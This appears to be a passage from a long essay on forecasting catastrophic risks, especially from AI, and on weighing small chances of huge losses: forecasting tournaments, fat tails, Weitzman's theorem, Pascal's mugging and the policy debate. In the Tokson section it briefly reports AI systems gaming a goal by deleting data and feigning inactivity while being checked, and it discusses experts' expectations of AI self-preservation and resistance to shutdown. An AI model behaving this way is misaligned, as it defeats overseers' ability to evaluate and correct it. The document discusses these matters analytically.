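On other questions, forecasters expected too much progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram, while the two groups' median forecasts were 4.50 and 3.50 dollars, respectively. The tournament therefore doesn't support a general rule that technology arrives sooner than forecasters expect.

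Across all the questions that had answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. According to the institute, this was partly because many questions concerned improbable events that did not happen.

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were close to zero. The first 38 answers therefore give little reason to trust one side of the dispute about extinction over the other, although one side may still be closer to the truth.

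### Pandemics and the newer expert panel

Forecasts are easier to check when they tie a risk to a specific capability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years at a constant rate, that increase would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic from 3 to 14 per cent.

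The fivefold increase is a judgement about the extent to which higher test scores would lead to more epidemics. Someone who passes a written test still has to do the laboratory work. The research group Active Site later ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped people with that work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, and their estimates moved closer together. Participants in the 2022 tournament had no such trial to settle their disagreements.

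The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a panel that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. As in the tournament, a catastrophe meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, a much higher threshold than the million deaths in the Delphi survey. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 per cent chance, of an event by 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage.

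Even the 10 per cent estimate for rapid progress is slightly below the 12 per cent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. This shows that a period of unexpectedly fast progress need not lead to higher estimates of catastrophe. The two groups of experts are different, however, so individual experts may not have become less worried.

Such surveys need careful wording. In an earlier survey of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict how many of them would later judge that each scenario best matched reality. It first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities, then corrected its text after readers objected. The two can differ a lot, because someone who is 60 per cent sure of a scenario might expect nearly everyone to choose it.

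### Where the trends stood in November 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months, or grew about eightfold each year, a pace that Trout and colleagues also reported. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

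Forecasters have again had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

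One of the measure's two main weaknesses is its precision. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions, but that errors in estimating how long tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, a shift of that size equals only about five months of progress.

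The other weakness, that the tasks may not represent ordinary work, is harder to resolve. AI has improved most where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the internal figures grew as fast as METR's, the gap would amount to about 20 months of progress, but Naam finds that OpenAI's figure has grown more slowly.

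These disagreements extend to forecasts of when AI will surpass people. Naam notes that in some influential forecasts, AI will be able by 2027 to complete tasks that take people years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more cautious. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one in four chance that it happens by 2039 and a one in four chance that it happens after 2065.

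### What a surprise shows

When one improbable development happens, how much that should change estimates of the others depends on how they are connected. In a chain like Carlsmith's, faster progress is direct evidence only about the first steps, which concern whether powerful systems will exist and whether companies will want to build them. An olympiad medal shows that AI can solve hard problems, but not that AI systems will seek power or that people will fail to stop them.

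Speed can affect later steps indirectly, by leaving less time to prepare. The panel's experts had this in mind when they put the risk five times higher for rapid progress (10 per cent) than for slow progress (2 per cent). But someone who thought the two equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would start with an estimate of 6 per cent. Learning that progress will be rapid would raise that estimate to 10 per cent, which is less than double.

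A fair test of a forecaster also has to take every event the forecaster called improbable and check how many happened. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent developments a 5 per cent chance, about five should happen, and there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will. A critic who counts only the ones that happened can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look foolish. The tournament's failures on AI are some evidence of a real bias, because they all err in the same direction and match the earlier contest. They justify expecting faster AI progress than superforecasters predict, but not distrusting every low probability they give.

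Judging the later steps would require direct evidence about them, and experts approach those steps with very different views of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The rest see advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and they more often expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

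Respondents who worried least about AI also knew least about the central ideas of AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that explaining these ideas should come first. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about these ideas, so the survey cannot show that learning them would change anyone's mind. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

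The clusters also affect how estimates should be combined. People who think AI will have no dangerous goals also tend to think humans could switch it off, so their answers about different steps are linked. Similarly, participants in the tournament who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for nuclear war and pandemics. Averaging each step across a panel and then multiplying the averages ignores such links, and usually makes the overall risk look lower than the panel's average. It is better to have each person estimate the whole chain, then average the results and report how far apart they are.

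## How to weigh small chances of enormous losses

Forecasters who agreed on the probability of a catastrophe could still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. The usual method is to compare the cost of prevention with the reduction in expected loss, and the rarest outcomes can make up most of that loss. Suppose a technology could cause three kinds of disaster:

| Disaster | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
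|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| National | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Global | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | 8,000 |

The global disaster accounts for 88 per cent of the expected deaths, although it has less than a one in ten chance of happening in the next 100,000 years. If its yearly chance were 1 in 100,000 instead, the total expected deaths would rise from 9,100 to 81,100. No one could tell from any record of past disasters which figure was right.

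Climate change is a less extreme case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is at most 5 per cent. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to these outcomes. Quiggin adds that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are also extremely unlikely by this definition.

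### Losses without a finite average

With some fat-tailed losses, the rare outcomes contribute so much that the average is infinite. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of α, the average is:

E(X) = 1 + ∫₁^∞ x^(−α) dx

If α is above 1, this equals α ÷ (α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the integral grows without limit. The table shows how much losses in each range add to the average.

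| Size of loss | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 2.16 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.65 | 2.30 | 6.84 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.21 | 2.30 | 21.6 |
| All sizes | 3 | infinite | infinite |

When α is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit as larger ranges are included. When α is 0.5, each range adds about three times as much as the one before.

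Real losses have some upper limit, so Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, read such infinities as a sign that the data contain few or no losses near that limit. The limit then largely determines the average, as it did for epidemic deaths.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found a similar infinity without assuming a fat tail at the start. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derives what he calls the dismal theorem in four steps:

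1. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less. Economists often write this value, called marginal utility, as c^(−η), where c is consumption relative to today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a society with a tenth of today's consumption values an extra unit 100 times as much.
2. Future consumption depends on an uncertain parameter that scales the damage, loosely comparable to how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. If the logarithm of consumption has a normal distribution and everyone knows its spread, the expected value of an extra unit is finite.
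3. In practice people have to infer the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that remain possible gives a distribution whose tail follows a power law. More observations make that tail thinner, but it remains a power law.
4. As the logarithm of consumption falls, its probability shrinks only as a power, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually wins, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. On this reasoning, there is no limit to what society should pay today for one guaranteed unit in the future.

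Suppose the probability density is inversely proportional to the tenth power of the drop in the logarithm of consumption. Consumption at 1/22,000 of today's level is then about 1,000 times as likely as consumption at 1/485,000,000. But if η is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 485 million times as much in the poorer case.

Nobody could live at either level, and Weitzman's argument does not depend on them. He sets a floor under consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. That amount resembles the value of a statistical life, the total that many people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If η is 2, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption when survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption per person, and about 0.1 per cent when it is worth 1,000 times.

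According to the theorem itself, however many observations people have, the expected value of an extra unit grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises. At the 1 per cent floor an extra unit is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth today, and at the 0.1 per cent floor about a million times. The floor keeps the expected value finite, but an analyst who doesn't know which floor is right may still be unable to determine how much protection is worth buying.

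### When the theorem holds

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs two conditions. The value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and very low consumption must be likely enough for that rise to matter. Suppose the chance of consumption falling below a small fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^α. The expected value of an extra unit is then infinite only if η is at least α, so a fat tail alone does not make it infinite.

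Nordhaus tests the second condition on declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than about 15 per cent over a decade have a tail exponent of about 4.2. He concludes that if the exponent were 3, η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

That conclusion contains a slip. The formula in Nordhaus's draft uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the tail exponent he estimated, so with a tail exponent of 3 the threshold for η is 3. For the worst declines, of more than 70 per cent, he estimated an exponent of only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) gives 1.5 to 4 as the range economists usually use for η. The record of national collapses is therefore weaker evidence against the theorem than Nordhaus suggests, although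 it provides little evidence about a worldwide fall towards zero.

His objection to the first condition is stronger. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and deflecting it would cost 10 trillion dollars. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has no limit, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves like that, and few people think it should.

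Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, points out that Nordhaus uses the same utility formula in his own climate models. If that formula gives absurd answers about catastrophes, the results of those models also depend on a choice nobody has justified for extreme cases.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem doesn't include policy. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they would not affect what we should do, however bad they were. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013) examines this objection. A society that could save consumption for later with certainty would save a limited amount, because even a small guaranteed reserve keeps consumption above zero. But cutting emissions only changes the odds of different outcomes, without guaranteeing a reserve.

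Millner therefore adds a policy to the model. In one version, damage grows with the square of warming, and the probability density of extreme warming falls with the square of the temperature. If η is above 1.5 and emission cuts do not thin the tail, expected welfare is infinitely bad at every level of spending. Millner concludes that adding a policy does not avoid the theorem's result, but changing the utility formula does.

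### What a limit on losses changes

Pindyck makes that change by assuming that beyond some temperature an extra unit of consumption stops becoming more valuable. He compares a thin-tailed distribution of warming with a fat-tailed one, both with about a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. His formulas, with η at 2, give these expected values for an extra unit, where 1 is its value without any warming:

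| Warming beyond which its value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13 | infinite |

With any limit, society can again weigh the cost of prevention against its benefit. If the limit is low enough, the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one, because moderately severe warming is more likely under the thin tail. Pindyck concludes that knowing whether a tail is fat or thin gives little guidance by itself.

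The same figures also support Weitzman. Raising the limit from 5°C to 20°C increases the value by about a quarter with a thin tail, but by more than 160 per cent with a fat one. A limit restores ordinary trade-offs, but with a fat tail the right amount to spend still depends heavily on where the limit is.

Pindyck adds that climate change competes with other possible catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism and a highly contagious virus. If there were 12 of them, and preventing each would be worth 10 per cent of GDP when considered alone, preventing all 12 would take 120 per cent of GDP. No society could afford that, so the amount worth spending on each has to fall once people consider them together.

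### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Economists limit the value of consumption partly to avoid absurd results. Philosophers ask whether those results are absurd, and what we must give up to avoid them. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can be better than the certainty of a modest one. Harris, in *Summary*, retells an example from Wilkinson's paper. A donor with £1,500 can buy mosquito nets that will probably save a life, or support a project to simulate human brains that is probably physically impossible but might allow valuable life to continue almost indefinitely. If the possible gain is large enough, the brain simulation project has the higher expected value.

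Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky introduced in 2007, shows how someone who minimises expected losses can be exploited. A stranger demands 10 euros and threatens to use magical powers to kill 10²⁰ people if he doesn't get it. If the victim gives the threat a one in 10¹⁵ chance of being true, refusing means 100,000 expected deaths, so anyone who minimises expected deaths should pay. If the victim thinks the threat is even less likely, the mugger can threaten to kill more people.

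One response is to treat larger threats as less believable. If a threat to kill ten times as many people is at least ten times less likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by raising the number. This is a reasonable answer to strangers who invent numbers, but it does not help with a real danger whose tail exponent is below 1, because the probability then falls more slowly than the harm grows.

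Another approach is to ignore all probabilities below some level, such as one in a million, but the result then depends on how finely someone has divided the risk. If a disaster could happen in 1,000 separate ways, each with a one in two million chance, this approach ignores all of them, even though their total chance is about one in 2,000.

Wilkinson argues that every way of rejecting fanaticism has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose someone can save one life for certain, or accept a 1 per cent lower chance of success in return for saving ten times as many. Most people would take the trade, and would take it again from the new position. After 3,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 12 trillion. A person who rejects that final gamble has to refuse one of the trades, even though each looks attractive by itself, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something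 better.

Limiting how much value the world can contain avoids the final gamble but has the stranger consequence that the right choice today can depend on how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt, because additional lives count for less as the total approaches the limit. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must treat gambles with the same structure differently or let minute differences in probability decide what they do. They often also have to refuse to rank two gambles even when they know how they would rank them if they learned more. Wilkinson finds fanaticism plausible compared with these consequences.

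This makes it hard to dismiss small probabilities on principle, but it does not make any particular small probability credible. The possibility that an argument is flawed adds risk to a reassuring estimate. It also makes a promise of enormous gain unreliable, since a mistaken calculation can exaggerate the gain as easily as the danger. Many disputes about catastrophe concern chances of 1 per cent or more, which people take seriously in ordinary life.

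### Ruin

In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Taleb and four co-authors argued that cost-benefit analysis breaks down when an action could cause ruin, because ruin ends the series of gains and losses that would otherwise average out. They wrote that those who want to take such an action should have to show that it is safe. Their rule, like Taleb's later one about pandemics, covered only harms that could spread through a whole system. They applied it to genetically modified crops.

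A bet can have a high expected gain and still ruin almost everyone who keeps taking it. Suppose each round of a game gives a player a 99 per cent chance of increasing their wealth by half and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all. The expected gain is 48.5 per cent a round, so someone who maximises expected wealth should stake everything every time. After 500 rounds, more than 99 per cent of such players have nothing, but the few others are so rich that the average is still enormous.

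The argument is strongest against a policy of repeatedly accepting small risks of ruin, because by the repeated-exposure formula a risk of one in 10,000 a year becomes a 63 per cent chance of ruin over 10,000 years. It applies less directly to a danger that people face only once, and it is somewhat weaker if the yearly risk keeps falling.

It also assumes that refusing to act is safe. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of ruin from natural pandemics and other causes, and a new technology would halve that risk but add a one-time 1 per cent risk of ruin. Over a century, the total risk is 9.5 per cent without the technology and 5.8 per cent with it. But if the benefit lasted less than about 20 years, adopting the technology would be more dangerous than refusing it. Even someone who cares only about avoiding ruin has to estimate and compare probabilities here.

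### Choosing by the worst case

People who can't estimate probabilities might instead follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In his 2020 article *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this as a general rule for regulation. It would require an official to ban a product worth 100 million euros if there were any chance that it would instead cause a loss of 1 million.

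Sunstein defends the maximin rule under narrow conditions. It can make sense if the worst outcome is catastrophic, officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, and avoiding the worst one does not cost too much or sacrifice very large gains. Without the last condition, maximin would allow any sacrifice to prevent any imaginable disaster. But applying that condition requires someone to estimate the costs and how large the lost gains might be, even when officials cannot assign probabilities.

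Precaution can also have a catastrophic worst case. A ban on a dangerous line of biological research might prevent an engineered pandemic, but it might also leave the world without a vaccine against a natural one. Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option in such cases, including doing nothing. Maximin gives a clear answer only if one of the worst cases is less bad than the other.

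The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) puts figures on this trade-off in a set of slides. He imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. People with low risk aversion (η = 1) would accept a 33 per cent chance of death. More risk-averse people (η = 2 or 3) would accept 2 per cent or less, because more consumption adds little to lives that are already comfortable. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even people with η = 3 would accept about 25 per cent.

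The last result follows from treating extinction as only the death of everyone now alive. On that view, a death from AI is no worse than a death from cancer, and only the total risk matters. People who also care whether humanity continues would accept much less risk, since cancer does not threaten humanity's survival.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Spending a lot on prevention can also make sense if we value only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley make this case for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the values that government agencies already place on small reductions in risk. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

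One calculation starts from Toby Ord's published estimates for the next century, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the total is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade at a constant rate. The calculation puts the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The independence assumption matters little, because the total has to be between 10 and 18 per cent however the three risks are linked.

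Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures costing less than 400 billion dollars over a decade and assume that it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At 7 million dollars per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
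- Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces the benefit to 646 billion dollars, which is still more than the cost.

About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, and the figures exclude deaths abroad. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If each life is valued at 11.8 million dollars and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefit of a reduction that size is more than 20 times the cost.

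The argument depends mostly on the assumed reduction in risk. On the cautious figures, the package pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, preventing one in every 30 catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the true risk were ten times lower, it would have to prevent one in three. Shulman and Thornley base their assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points on a judgement about what seems plausible, not on evidence from similar programmes.

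The package is also less informative about AI than its framing suggests. About 300 billion of its roughly 320 billion dollars in itemised costs is for preventing pandemics, and at most 10 billion is for AI safety and governance. A package can pass the test as a whole even if some parts would fail. The pandemic measures have separate support, because Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars. Reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth 32 billion dollars a year, even without counting any larger catastrophe.

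### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks for the point at which spending more would cost people more than the added safety is worth to them, rather than testing one package. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States.

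How much of that is worth paying depends on how well the money works. In the model, yearly spending of x, as a share of GDP, reduces the risk of extinction to:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and a measures how effective the spending is. In his baseline, Jones assumes a one-time risk of 1 per cent after ten years, half of which is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He sets η at 2, values a life at about 180 times a year's consumption and gives no weight to future generations.

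| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

In the baseline, this spending lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. He grants that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount.

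Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, including risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These figures depend on the ranges Jones chose, since nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. He told Stanford's business school that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", as Gilson (2026) reports, and put the minimum at 1 per cent of GDP, or more than 310 billion dollars a year.

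Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 40 billion dollars a year, less than a hundredth of the best amount to spend in Jones's baseline. The two results are compatible, because a package can be well worth buying and still be far smaller than the best amount. But Jones's result is much more sensitive to the estimate of risk. If his other baseline figures stay the same, the best amount drops to zero once the risk over the decade is below about 0.24 per cent.

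That threshold lies between the estimates of AI experts and superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1.1 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.03 per cent. If the danger arrives after 20 years, optimal spending in Jones's model is about 11 per cent of GDP a year on the experts' figure and nothing on the superforecasters'. Because the benefit of spending is proportional to the risk, people who are unsure which figure to believe should average the two, weighted by how likely they think each is to be right. Spending becomes worthwhile once they give the experts' figure about a one in six chance.

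## The dispute over whether tail risk should guide AI policy

Averaging the experts' estimate with the superforecasters' makes sense only if both contain some information. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should use neither. They don't object to forecasting as research. But a government that restricts open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, has to justify the restriction to the people and companies that benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor think no published estimate of extinction risk is good enough to justify it.

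### Past cases, theory and track records

Forecasters can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar cases. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents this way, and choosing different past cases might change their estimate by 20 per cent. People have compared extinction caused by AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

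A reliable theory can make up for a lack of similar cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but researchers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. The method resembles fitting a tail to data on past epidemics, but physics supports the extrapolation. AI risk depends on inventions and politics, for which no comparable theory exists.

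The remaining basis for estimating the risk is personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, unsupported by quantitative models.

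Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records cannot be used to tell who exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability of an event. Another does the same, except that they say 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, the first forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to reliably outscore the second under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

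The conclusion that no one could detect the exaggeration is too strong. Comparing scores takes so many forecasts because the two forecasters agree on 99 per cent of the events. Checking only the events that the second forecaster put at 1 per cent would be much quicker. If those forecasts were right, about 20 out of 2,000 such events would happen, but because they are exaggerated, only about 10 would. Even so, few forecasters have made 2,000 predictions about rare events, and a good record on coups or epidemics might not carry over to AI. The lack of comparable cases is therefore the stronger objection.

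Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may add to the bias. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per cent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 per cent, which is fifty times the lower figure. However, this does not distort policy, because expected loss depends on the average.

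### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people staying in control. They recommend building resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which could create single points of failure.

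Resilience has a clear advantage against converging crises because better defences against cyberattacks or disease outbreaks reduce the average number of further failures that each failure causes, whatever caused the first one. These defences help much less against a disaster from which nobody recovers, so the case for relying on resilience depends on judging such a disaster very unlikely.

In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about a risk they consider too uncertain to estimate. A reader commented below the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions, so policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. A policy that works only if the risk is negligible relies on a low estimate, just as much as a ban relies on a high one.

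### The reply from law

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, University of Utah law professor Tokson (2024) argues that governments have never waited for exact probabilities. They have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification while scientists could only estimate the dangers, though he concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of these. He also criticizes the principle behind the demand for proof, that a state should not restrict freedom because of disputed beliefs a reasonable person could reject. This principle, he argues, would invalidate a large share of existing law if applied consistently.

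Tokson recommends the maximin rule but does not consider whether slowing AI might itself risk a comparable disaster. He allows that regulation could be wrong if officials judge that the lost benefits outweigh the harms.

His other argument is that the estimates do draw on past events, if forecasters divide the danger into parts:

- AI already exceeds human ability in narrow areas such as chess, which bears on whether it could do so generally.
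- Existing systems have pursued the wrong goal. One learned to sort data quickly by deleting it all, and another pretended to be inactive when researchers were checking.
- Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

Tokson proposes estimating the probability of each part and multiplying the estimates. The precedents show that each part can happen, but they do not establish its probability, because the estimate depends on which precedents a forecaster chooses. If one forecaster's precedents suggest 20 per cent for each of the three parts and another's suggest 80 per cent, the first gets a product of 0.8 per cent and the second gets 51 per cent. An official who accepted that whole range could not use it to set a budget, but would have good reason not to ignore the danger.

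Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. He does not name the survey. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for extinction by 2100.

Another reply comes from *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, which warns that uncertainty makes it tempting to delay and that the chance to govern AI effectively may have passed by the time governments act. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to respond faster to new evidence. Both sides could therefore support measures that gather evidence and let governments act quickly later, such as independent testing and incident reporting. They would still disagree about restricting development before such evidence arrives.

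### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Even a real danger can receive too much attention. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many define AI by comparing it with humans, and that some assume machines will become conscious without explaining how. Many also give probabilities and dates, which in their view makes guesses look more precise than they are. Almost none of the papers discuss what advanced AI would depend on, such as chips, investment, data centres and the companies that own them.

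Bareis and colleagues argue that political attention is limited, so focusing on a possible future leaves less for other problems. They would rather direct it to the power of large technology companies, society's dependence on private infrastructure, and police use of AI against vulnerable groups. They describe extinction scenarios as closer to "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones.

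The review is good evidence of what these papers leave out. But it does not measure how legislators spend their time or how governments spend money, so it cannot show that one worry has displaced another. It also searched only two academic databases, and much of the writing on AI safety appears elsewhere.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested more directly whether talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms, in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading headlines about catastrophic AI risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, however, and a parliament that can pass only one AI bill might still have to choose which of the two to address.

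An earlier version of the argument appeared in June 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) replied that the worse a potential failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He argued that the editors therefore needed very strong evidence to dismiss the danger, and he thought they could not have had it.

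His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about launching in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated about 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in the loss of the crew.

Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a rough upper limit for acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. If developers released 100 powerful models a year and each carried that risk, the chance of disaster over a century would be about 0.1 per cent. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is higher, at 0.38 per cent.

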